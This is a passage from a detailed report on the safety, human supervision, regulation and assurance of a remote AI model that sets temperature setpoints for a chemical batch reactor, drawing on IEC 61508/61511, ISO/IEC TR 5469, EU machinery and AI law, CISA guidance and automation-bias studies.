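Corrosion damages a vessel gradually, even when the temperature stays well below the safety system's limit of 110 °C. Suppose that running at 88 °C instead of 82 °C doubles the rate at which the vessel wall corrodes, from 0.1 to 0.2 mm a year. If the wall has 3 mm to spare, that lasts 15 years instead of 30, and an inspector who follows the original schedule may arrive too late. The plant would need to measure the wall and revise the inspection schedule when the model changes how it runs the reactor.

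Off-specification product can also leave the plant without placing a demand on the safety system. A setpoint that is too low may leave unreacted material in a batch, and that material could then react in a storage tank with no cooling. In other industries, the product might be a weak component that breaks months later. A quality test before release can catch such faults, but a temperature trip cannot.

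### Ordinary control under IEC 61511

IEC 61511's rules for the ordinary control system apply whether or not it contains AI. If the control system is not built to the standard, it must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety instrumented system (SIS). Engineers may still count the control system as a layer of protection, but they can only claim that it reduces risk by less than a factor of 10. To claim more, they must build it to IEC 61511.

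These rules determine how much risk reduction a plant can claim for the local command check. Suppose all the reactor's demands come from bad setpoints, and a check running on ordinary control equipment stops almost nine in ten of them. Demands then fall from one a year to just over 0.1 a year, which brings the reactor nearly back to one event in 2,000 years.

However, Lundteigen's method gives the control system no credit if it caused the event. An assessor who regards the remote model and the check as parts of one control system could therefore refuse to count the check. The plant would have a better case if the check ran on separate equipment with its own data.

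### AI inside a safety function

The restrictions are much tighter if AI decides when to trip. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a less strict rule, in which the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards, states that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on the subject. All three readings give engineers a good reason to keep the fixed threshold for the reactor's SIL 2 trip.

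Lundteigen explains the conflict by comparing AI with the properties IEC 61508 expects of safety software. Engineers should be able to specify the software correctly, but a trained model gets its specification indirectly, from training data. They should also be able to understand the software, review it for design faults and predict its behaviour. These are all harder with a trained model than with a short program.

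Engineers once had similar doubts about all software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays, and many specialists objected that programmable controllers were less transparent, could hide faults for years and were too easy to change. The industry developed methods to deal with these problems, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. AI may eventually gain acceptance in the same way, but the earlier methods relied heavily on restricting programs to forms people could check, and nobody can simplify a large neural network that way without making it much less useful.

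### The scheme in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 addresses this gap. It covers AI used inside a safety function, in equipment that non-AI safety functions protect, and to design safety functions. It also gives an example classification with six usage levels, shown here with cases from the reactor.

| Level | Role of the AI | Reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model decides when to trip |
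| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for signs of a failing trip thermometer |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can make automated decisions | AI writes the trip program |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | AI suggests tests for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The remote model changes how often the trip has to act |
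| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | An isolated model schedules deliveries |

The reactor's model belongs in Level C, for which ISO gives the example of AI that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". It does not qualify for Level D, even though the trip has separate hardware, because Level D also requires the AI to have no impact on the safety function. The model raises demands on the trip from 0.1 to one a year.

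Even Level C is a slightly awkward fit. According to a note in the report, it includes AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the plant can meet its target only while the model keeps demands low, the model's failure is critical regardless of the level assigned to it.

The second part of the classification concerns the technology:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
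- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

Parts of the same product can belong to different classes. ISO places the software libraries beneath a neural network in Class I if engineers have reviewed them systematically, but considers deep-learning models more likely to be Class II or III. The reactor's simple process model, in which an engineer can read the 0.4, could probably be Class I. A neural network that chooses setpoints from 300 readings would be Class II at best, and its owner would have to determine which extra tests and safeguards were enough.

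The scheme also allows only Level D models to keep learning in use. Levels A to C allow training only during development, which rules out a reactor model that learns from each batch. Daily retraining, as in the two commercial buildings, might fit if engineers treated every version as a new development and assessed it before release, but few plants could do that every day. ISO warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the model moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

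Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that a technical report contains no requirements, although courts may treat it as evidence of good professional practice. He also argues that the report's description of AI does not suit control. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction, whereas a controller sends commands and receives the results as feedback. His examples include a NASA aircraft in which a neural network translated the pilots' usual commands into changes in engine thrust.

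Ladkin calls this difference irreconcilable but acknowledges that the report allows for outputs other than predictions. His objection applies best to a network that outputs setpoints directly. Software like Google's, which predicts the effects of many settings and then picks one, is closer to what the report describes. Even in such software, the rule that picks the setting can affect safety as much as the predictions do.

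### Rules still being written

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to ISO, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples, and ISO records that the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. BSI reports that AI specialists and the functional safety committee are writing the series together. This should help, because IEC 61508 offers little guidance on learned models. But a committee draft can still change, so plant designers should not rely on its details yet.

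The new series also covers functional safety and AI in general, but a remote controller adds a network and a provider. Ali and colleagues list IEC 61508, the industrial security standard IEC 62443 and several others, and conclude that none "was written for cloud-in-the-loop feedback". In their view, no one has yet worked out how to relate evidence about fallback controllers, updates and audits to SILs, or how to certify the handover between cloud and local control.

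The reactor's owner can already have the trip assessed under existing standards, because the trip works the same way whichever computer chose the setpoint. The owner would find it much harder to show that demands on the trip will stay at 0.1 a year after the vendor's next update, and the figure of once in 2,000 years depends as much on that rate as on the trip.

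## Can human operators supervise it?

An operator who catches a bad setpoint early prevents a demand on the trip, so good supervision could offset some of the extra demands that a remote model causes. But the operator needs enough time and independent information to recognise the mistake, and a model that writes a setpoint every five minutes leaves little time to check each one.

### Three kinds of supervision

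"Human in the loop" can describe three different jobs.

| Role | What the person must know | Time available in the reactor example | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | Whether this setpoint suits this batch | Up to five minutes, until the next recommendation | Accept, change or reject the setpoint |
| Watching and intervening | What the process should be doing, and how to run it without the AI | About six minutes on the night of the trip | Change the setpoint, switch off the AI or shut down the reactor |
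| Reviewing afterwards | What the model received and returned, and how the batch turned out | Days or weeks | Tighten the limits, ask for retraining or withdraw the model |

Only operator approval can stop a bad command before it takes effect. But rejecting a command isn't always safe, because the old setpoint stays in force. On the night of the trip, the old setpoint of 82 °C may also have been too hot for the new raw material.

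A reviewer cannot save the batch but can use evidence that arrives later, such as the corrected laboratory analysis. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If 10 of a month's 8,640 setpoints were dangerous, a random sample of 200 would have only a 21% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would do better to start with the commands that the local check rejected, the times operators stepped in and the first batches of any new material.

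### How long the operator has

Process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The bad setpoint arrived at 02:10, and the reactor reached 110 °C at 02:40. If it was then warming by 3 °C a minute, without the trip it would have passed the vessel's safe limit of 120 °C at about 02:43, giving a process safety time of about 33 minutes.

The operator had much less time than that. As in the earlier example, full cooling can save this batch only if it takes effect by the time the reactor reaches 86 °C, and the cooling takes two minutes to respond. With the reactor warming by 0.5 °C a minute, the operator had until about 02:16 to lower the setpoint.

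| Time | Reactor temperature | Normal response to a setpoint of 88 °C | What could still prevent overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | 82 °C | 82 °C | Lowering the setpoint |
| 02:15 | About 84.5 °C | 84.4 °C | Lowering the setpoint |
| 02:20 | 87 °C | 85.8 °C | Emergency shutdown |
| 02:25 | 88 °C | 86.7 °C | Emergency shutdown |
| 02:40 | 110 °C | 87.7 °C | Emergency shutdown, which the trip starts |

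At 02:15 the reactor looked almost identical to a healthy one. The first clear sign of trouble came at 02:20, too late for lowering the setpoint to help. An alarm at 84 °C would have left the operator only two minutes to act, and it would sound in every batch that is supposed to run at 86 °C. To act by 02:16, the operator would have had to know that the analysis described the wrong batch.

The operator in the example lowered the setpoint at 02:31, six minutes after the coolant valve was fully open. Six minutes is fairly quick for noticing, diagnosing and responding to a problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic paper on this subject, Bainbridge (1983) observes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system must act on much less information.

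Bainbridge concludes that manual shutdown is suitable if operators can leave the process for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She argues that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The reactor is slow enough for a manual shutdown but too fast for an operator to diagnose the problem and save the batch.

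### 5,760 approvals a day

At 288 decisions a day for each setpoint, a plant with 20 setpoints would need 5,760 approvals a day, or one every 15 seconds. If a proper check took two minutes, eight people would have to be checking decisions at all times.

An operator who clicked "approve" every time would almost always be right. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and one operator handles all 20 setpoints for eight hours. That operator would see 1,920 commands per shift and encounter a dangerous one about once every five shifts. For the single reactor, the operator would encounter one about once every 104 shifts. The log of an operator who approved everything would look the same as that of an operator who checked carefully.

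Bainbridge describes a similar weakness in the older practice of making operators write down readings to keep them attentive. People can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

She also sees a deeper problem with approval, which is that a plant installs a computer because it can consider more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. This argument is strongest for fine optimisation, such as choosing between 84 and 85 °C. An operator who cannot outperform the model can still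 catch a gross error, such as an analysis from the wrong batch.

### When the advice is wrong

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Experiments have measured this by giving people good advice for a while and then bad advice.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and, if the participant agreed, carried out the repair. The participants had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and the experimenters had warned them to check every diagnosis. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen an earlier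 failure.

Of the 11 people who followed the wrong advice, six had not checked all the necessary readings, but the other five had opened every one. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in. A plant's record of which screens an operator opened therefore cannot prove that the operator checked a setpoint.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) cites two earlier experiments of this kind with higher error rates, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. If the reactor's operators missed 20% of dangerous setpoints, approval would cut demands on the trip from one a year to 0.2, but only to 0.75 if they missed 75%. Approval could therefore be useful, but the plant would need to measure its own operators' performance before claiming much risk reduction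 from it.

These rates may not apply to a plant. The students in the 2010 experiment saw only five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and which number they saw had no significant effect. Reactor operators might see thousands. They would also have more experience, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for measuring complacency, reports that both experts and novices monitor automation too little, and that this is more likely when the automation is highly reliable.

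The aid may also err more often when operators are less able to catch its mistakes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a ship-steering experiment in which the researchers made the aid err more often on harder problems, because they considered this highly plausible for real systems. Similarly, a reactor model is more likely to be wrong about an unusual raw material, and the operator also has the least experience for judging its output in that case.

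### What control-room experiments show

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested support for operators in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers recruited 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, and analysed the results of 87. One group had only basic equipment. The second also had a system that prioritised alarms, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added an AI that detected faults early and recommended recovery steps.

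In the two simpler scenarios, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, participants spent 18 minutes trying to keep a reactor from overheating while many alarms sounded. The AI made no significant difference to the error rate in that scenario, but with 21 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Participants made fewer errors with prioritised alarms (p = 0.034), but this was one of about 30 comparisons between the same two groups, so it could easily be a chance result.

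In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues used the same simulator with 47 participants. They reported that AI support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. However, they treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and scored participants who received suggestions partly on how closely they followed them. Neither study tested what operators do when the AI is wrong, so both provide evidence that AI can help operators but little evidence about whether operators can supervise AI.

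The hardest scenario also matters for the reactor because a bad setpoint may set off many alarms at once. CISA warns that AI can add false alarms, which distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

### Watching and taking over

If operators do not approve each command, they have to watch for trouble. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for no more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice if the alarms fail.

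Taking over also requires skill. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators bring a process to a new target smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth. Operators who only monitor lose this skill over time, so they are out of practice when the process behaves unusually and needs more skill than normal. The automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, and she worried that the next generation would not have their knowledge.

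Her argument about skill loss is persuasive, but she does not measure how fast it happens. The 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues provide some evidence. In the first, 56 engineering students worked either by hand or with one of three automated aids. The aids improved performance, but people using the most automated one had problems when they went back to working by hand. Automation bias appeared with all three aids, including the one that only diagnosed the fault and left the response to the person. An advisory AI may therefore preserve operators' skills better without making them more critical of its advice.

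Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study that suggests the opposite. In it, people coped better with a complete failure of the automation if they had used an aid that acted unless they vetoed it. They seem to have spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the time pressure differed between the groups, and practice effects were strong, so the study only weakly supports using a system that proceeds unless someone objects.

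### Official guidance and Google's operators

CISA advises limiting active AI control without a human in the loop. It expects human oversight to catch errors and keep operators trained for emergencies. Google's data-centre operators had worked this way, but they complained about the effort and asked whether the same savings were possible without it.

Both positions have some support. Gamble and Gao report that the advisory system had taught operators better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, so the manual stage had value beyond catching errors. But the operators' complaint is unsurprising given the number of approvals. The complaint is evidence about workload and does not show that direct control was safer. Data-centre cooling also poses different hazards from a reactive chemical batch.

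The practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Google's operators could override the AI at any time. For AI that actively changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to call in a person. Either way, software could handle routine changes within tight limits while people decide the unusual cases. This seems better than having people routinely approve changes, provided the software can recognise an unusual case.

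### Making supervision effective

**Operators could make fewer, more meaningful decisions.** The reactor's operator could approve one plan per batch instead of 288 setpoints a day. The plan would identify the raw material and limit the model to a narrow temperature range, such as 80 to 84 °C. Any request outside that range would need separate approval. The operator could then spend 15 minutes on each plan, enough time to check that the batch number on the analysis matches the one on the delivery.

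**Independent measurements.** If the approval screen had shown only the data that the model received, 88 °C might have looked reasonable, because the operator would have seen the same outdated analysis. An explanation based on those data would have had the same fault. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. The software in Abbas and colleagues' experiment added another useful check by displaying the AI's exact recommendation only if the value fell within a range calculated by a separate, more readable model. Otherwise, it displayed the range.

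**Practised takeover.** Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. If the reactor runs one batch a day and operators run every tenth batch without the AI, each member of a team of five would run about seven batches a year. Normal batches do not teach anyone to handle a runaway reaction, so the team would need a simulator to practise that. The exercises should include wrong advice from the AI, since people who had seen the aid fail made fewer errors in the 2010 experiment. This may not be enough, because *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that training, prompts to verify and exposure to failures had so far had little success.

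**Operators need authority to switch the AI off without penalty.** The operators in Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. In the reactor, a phone call could use up most of the six minutes. Operators also need permission to shut down the reactor, because switching off the AI at 02:31 would have come too late. If their bonuses depend on output, or managers question every interruption, they will tend to wait until they are certain. Switching the AI off needlessly does little harm compared with waiting too long. Two needless switch-offs a month, each lasting half an hour, would leave the plant without AI control for 12 hours a year and would regularly test the fallback controller.

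## What do laws and official guidance require?

Current law sets few requirements for a remote model that chooses setpoints and performs no safety function. The strictest rules on AI in machines apply to systems that protect people, which would include the example reactor's trip at 110 °C if a learned model operated it. Official guidance covers models like the reactor's more directly, but it is voluntary. The reactor's owner therefore has to work out how far general duties on machinery and chemical plants apply to software on someone else's server.

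### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machinery sold or put into use in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It defines machinery, roughly, as a set of linked parts that has a drive system and at least one moving part. The reactor's stirrer and pumps seem to fit this definition.

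Annex I, Part A of the regulation lists six higher-risk categories, two of which concern machine learning: safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" and machinery with such systems built in. An outside body must assess products in all six categories, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*.

Both machine-learning categories apply only to systems that perform a safety function. A safety function is one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that adjusts its own weights during use clearly qualifies. A vendor that retrains a model every month and freezes it in between could argue that the model does not evolve by itself, because the vendor's engineers change its behaviour.

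Section 1.2.1 of Annex III limits what such systems may do and requires records:

- **Limits on learning.** The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- **Limits on action.** A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
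- **Software versions.** A log must cover interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.
- **Decisions.** Self-evolving machines must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year.

Both records serve only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. A plant owner could not rely on this section to get them for an accident investigation.

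### Whether the regulation covers a remote optimiser

The reactor's model performs no safety function, so it needs no third-party assessment under Annex I. The one-year record does not cover the model's decisions either, so this regulation would not have required anyone to record why it returned 88 °C on the night of the trip.

Other parts of Annex III affect the model indirectly, because they apply to the machine it controls. The European Union requires manufacturers to ensure that hazards do not arise from errors in the control logic, from a remote device communicating with the machine, or from losing a network connection, regaining it or having it fluctuate. A fallback controller could therefore breach the regulation if it made the setpoint jump hazardously each time the connection dropped and returned.

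Annex III also addresses two of the problems with human supervision. Manufacturers should avoid monitoring tasks that require long periods of concentration. Where relevant, they should also design self-evolving machines to show operators their planned actions and the reasons for them. The second requirement is hard to satisfy because current explanation tools are limited.

These duties fall on the manufacturer of the machinery, which must keep the equipment safe whatever a cloud service sends. They do not clearly oblige the cloud vendor to test its model. A machine must also be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its installed software. But a remote model is not installed on the machine, so on a literal reading, the vendor could replace it without creating any of the required evidence.

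Adding an optimiser to existing equipment may count as a "substantial modification". To qualify, the change must be one the manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. The reactor's model increases a risk because it places more demands on the trip. If the plant then needs a second trip in the same safety controller, the change probably qualifies. An owner who thinks the existing trip is sufficient could conclude that it does not.

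### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in certain products that require third-party assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed how these duties apply to machinery.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

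Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, adds that the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements still apply in full.

The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not count. But the next paragraph of the law still includes any AI system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

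It is hard to tell which paragraph would apply to the reactor's model. The vendor sells it to optimise production, which suggests that the exclusion applies. But a mistaken setpoint of 88 °C for the reactive raw material could overheat the reactor and injure someone if there were no trip, which suggests that the exclusion does not apply. With the trip, the same mistake normally ends in a safe shutdown. The European Union does not specify in these paragraphs whether to judge the model with or without the plant's other safeguards.

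An optimiser that could destroy equipment without endangering anyone also seems to remain excluded, because the paragraph that brings systems back into scope mentions only health and safety, not property.

### Less duplication or weaker protection

The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE was among the industry groups that campaigned for the change. Its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that manufacturers will no longer face "double conformity assessment". It estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company will save up to €600,000 in the first year, based on a 2025 study from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute.

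"Double assessment" is also somewhat overstated. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to include its checks in the assessment required by product law, and to combine their risk and quality management for both. But they would still have had to satisfy two overlapping laws, so some saving is plausible.

The European Trade Union Confederation argues in Social Europe that the change could weaken protection for workers. In its example, a forklift's AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The confederation points out that the AI Act has binding rules on matters such as data governance and cybersecurity, and claims that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It also objects that technical standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

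From January 2027, Annex III of the Machinery Regulation will restrict learned behaviour and require a year of records on safety decisions, so the claim about the regulation is overstated. These rules should cover the forklift's brake if it counts as self-evolving. The confederation is right that they are much narrower than the AI Act's, and they do not regulate the quality of training data. Its concern that a narrower definition could exclude AI-supported braking seems weaker under the adopted text, because an emergency brake exists to prevent injury.

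The confederation also describes a "two-year limbo" before the delegated acts have to apply, but other products face the same delay. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products that remain directly under the AI Act to the same date, 2 August 2028. The more serious risk is that the delegated acts will be weaker than the rules they replace. EUROGIP likewise concludes that the effect will depend on their precise content.

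### Critical infrastructure

The AI Act separately lists high-risk uses, including safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Omnibus left these uses directly under the AI Act, and their high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027. Providers will have to manage risks, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems will also have to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

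This list does not include chemical reactors, but it could cover a model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, if a wrong dose would endanger health. The new definition of a safety component matters most in cases like the waterworks, because it can determine whether the high-risk requirements apply.

Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does not, a vendor could retrain an old model for years without meeting the new requirements.

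The Omnibus also covers access to other companies' models. The provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaches of this duty can now lead to fines. Such an agreement could help with the investigation problems described earlier, but it gives rights to the provider, not to the plant that uses the system.

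A plant that turns an ordinary optimiser into a high-risk system can become its provider. The original vendor then has to supply documentation, describe known failure modes and allow access for testing. The vendor does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the product's terms could leave the plant without this help.

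Even companies that use low-risk AI systems must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them, though they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Guidance from security agencies

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies addresses AI in industrial control directly. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and how to develop it securely.
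2. Consider whether and how to use AI in the particular plant.
3. Establish governance, testing and assurance.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The recommendations described earlier on logs, outbound data and language models fall under these principles. CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control.

Its advice on vendors goes further than most of the laws discussed here. Operators should ask vendors for details of a product's AI features, a list of its software components and the location of any hosted models. They should control whether the vendor may train models on their data, and be able to switch off certain AI features. The vendor should also tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. In the reactor example, the owner could learn this way that the same model had mishandled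 a reactive raw material at another plant.

CISA describes all actions taken under the guidance as voluntary, but a plant can make much of the guidance binding by writing the same terms into its contract with the vendor. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards are designed mainly for office information technology, so a contract that only cites those standards could miss hazards specific to a plant.

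Two documents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre offer guidance but are not law. One, on moving supervisory control to the cloud, leaves the decision to the operator, who should base it on the risks and on whether the organisation and its technology are ready. The other, published with partner agencies in January 2026, sets out principles for connecting operational technology (OT), including limiting exposure, logging all connections and preparing an isolation plan. For the reactor, the plan would have to work in the middle of a batch, when cutting the connection also cuts off the source of new setpoints.

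### Drug manufacturing

Drug regulators have considered a much stricter approach to models that keep learning. The EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP) explains how manufacturers should ensure that medicines are consistently of the right quality. A proposed addition, Annex 22, would be devoted to AI. European medicines inspectors drafted it with an international network of inspectorates, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Consultation opened in July 2025.

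According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft annex said manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, such as large language models, in critical applications. This would rule out a controller that learned from each batch, but might allow a frozen model that engineers retrained, tested and approved again before use.

The objection to probabilistic models could also apply to cloud-hosted language models that appear fixed, because their answers can still vary with server load. A drug maker would need to know how the vendor runs the model as well as which model it is.

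The restriction may not be in the final annex. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop in the summer of 2026 and is reassessing the restriction. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a report by a consultancy, found no final version as of August. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the agency aims to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. Once final, the annex would still be guidance, and the binding duties would come from EU legislation.

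The US Food and Drug Administration raised the problem of cloud oversight in a 2023 discussion paper on AI in drug manufacturing. The agency noted that quality agreements between manufacturers and outside providers might not cover the risks of AI used for monitoring and control. It was also concerned that regulators could find continuously learning models difficult to assess. The agency asked for comments on the paper, which did not set rules.

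### Management of change in the United States

US chemical plants already have a legal duty that could apply when a remote AI model is updated. A 1992 process safety rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers workplaces that hold more than specified quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. The rule does not mention AI, but it requires a procedure called management of change.

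Before an employer changes a covered process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, its written procedure must address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it.

The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts up. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification as the part it replaces.

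Connecting the reactor to a remote model would clearly be a change. Raising the temperature from 82 to 84 °C probably would not be, if the original review had approved that range. New versions of the model are harder to classify. A non-mandatory appendix to OSHA's rule gives "computer program revisions" as an example of an equipment change, which suggests that employers should review them. The vendor might argue that a retrained model with the same inputs, outputs and limits is a replacement in kind.

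That reply is weak if the new version runs the process hotter, because that can increase demands on the trip even if every setpoint stays within its permitted range. A review should therefore compare how the old and new versions behave, which the owner can do only if the vendor announces the update in advance.

### Liability after an accident

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update under its control.

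If a worker is burned when the reactor overheats and makes a plausible claim against the vendor, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective, and the vendor has to prove otherwise. This gives vendors a reason to keep good records, since missing evidence could make a sound product harder to defend.

The directive helps the plant's owner much less, because it compensates individuals and does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. An owner whose reactor is ruined would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

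The evidence may also have been lawfully deleted before an injured worker sues. Claimants generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires the record of safety decisions to be kept for only one year.

### Who has to keep what evidence

The table applies the main rules to the records that the reactor's owner would want after the trip.

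| Rule | Who is responsible | Evidence | Minimum period | Gap in the reactor case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, safety software | Manufacturer must build in the log | Interventions and uploaded versions | Five years after upload | The remote model is not safety software |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machinery | Manufacturer must build in the recording | Decisions of software-based safety systems | One year | Does not cover ordinary setpoints |
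| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and user, each for logs it controls | Automatic logs | Six months | Chemical reactors are not on the list of high-risk uses |
| CISA guidance | Plant operator, voluntarily | AI inputs, outputs and times | None set | The vendor may hold the records |
| OSHA process safety rule | Employer | Change procedures, hazard analyses and incident reports | Life of the process for hazard analyses, five years for incident reports, none set for individual change reviews | Does not bind a remote vendor directly |
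| Product Liability Directive | The company that is sued | Relevant evidence that a court orders it to disclose | No general duty to create or keep records | Does not help the owner recover the cost of the reactor |

The rules in the table do not clearly require anyone to keep the exact version of the optimiser that ran at 02:10. Unless the contract requires the vendor to keep it, the owner may have a complete log of the night but no model to rerun the decision on.

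## What would adequate assurance look like?

Adequate assurance for the example reactor would be a written argument that remote setpoint control keeps risk within the level the plant has approved. It would include evidence for each step and a rule for reducing the model's authority when the evidence no longer holds. Engineers call this an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. The owner would have to secure some of the evidence by contract, because the law does not clearly require the vendor to keep it.

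### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts from a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the reactor stays below 110 °C if the connection fails". The evidence might be a series of tests in which engineers cut the connection during a batch. The argument explains why those tests support the claim, for instance because they covered every stage of the batch. A defeater is a reason the argument could still be wrong. For example, if the engineers ran all the tests in January, when the cooling water was cold, the result may not hold in August.

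A folder of test certificates contains evidence but no argument, so it doesn't show which certificates stop being useful when the plant changes supplier. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends assurance cases as the basis for auditing AI. It cites a NASA report that describes them as the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems. However, the paper also notes that the EU's aviation safety agency did not explicitly mention them in its guidance on machine learning.

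### The University of York's methods

The University of York has published one method for machine-learning components, AMLAS, and another for complete autonomous systems, SACE. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For the reactor's model, they might look like this:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the plant's safety requirements the model has to meet.
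2. **Requirements.** They translate these into properties they can test, such as "a more reactive raw material never leads to a higher setpoint".
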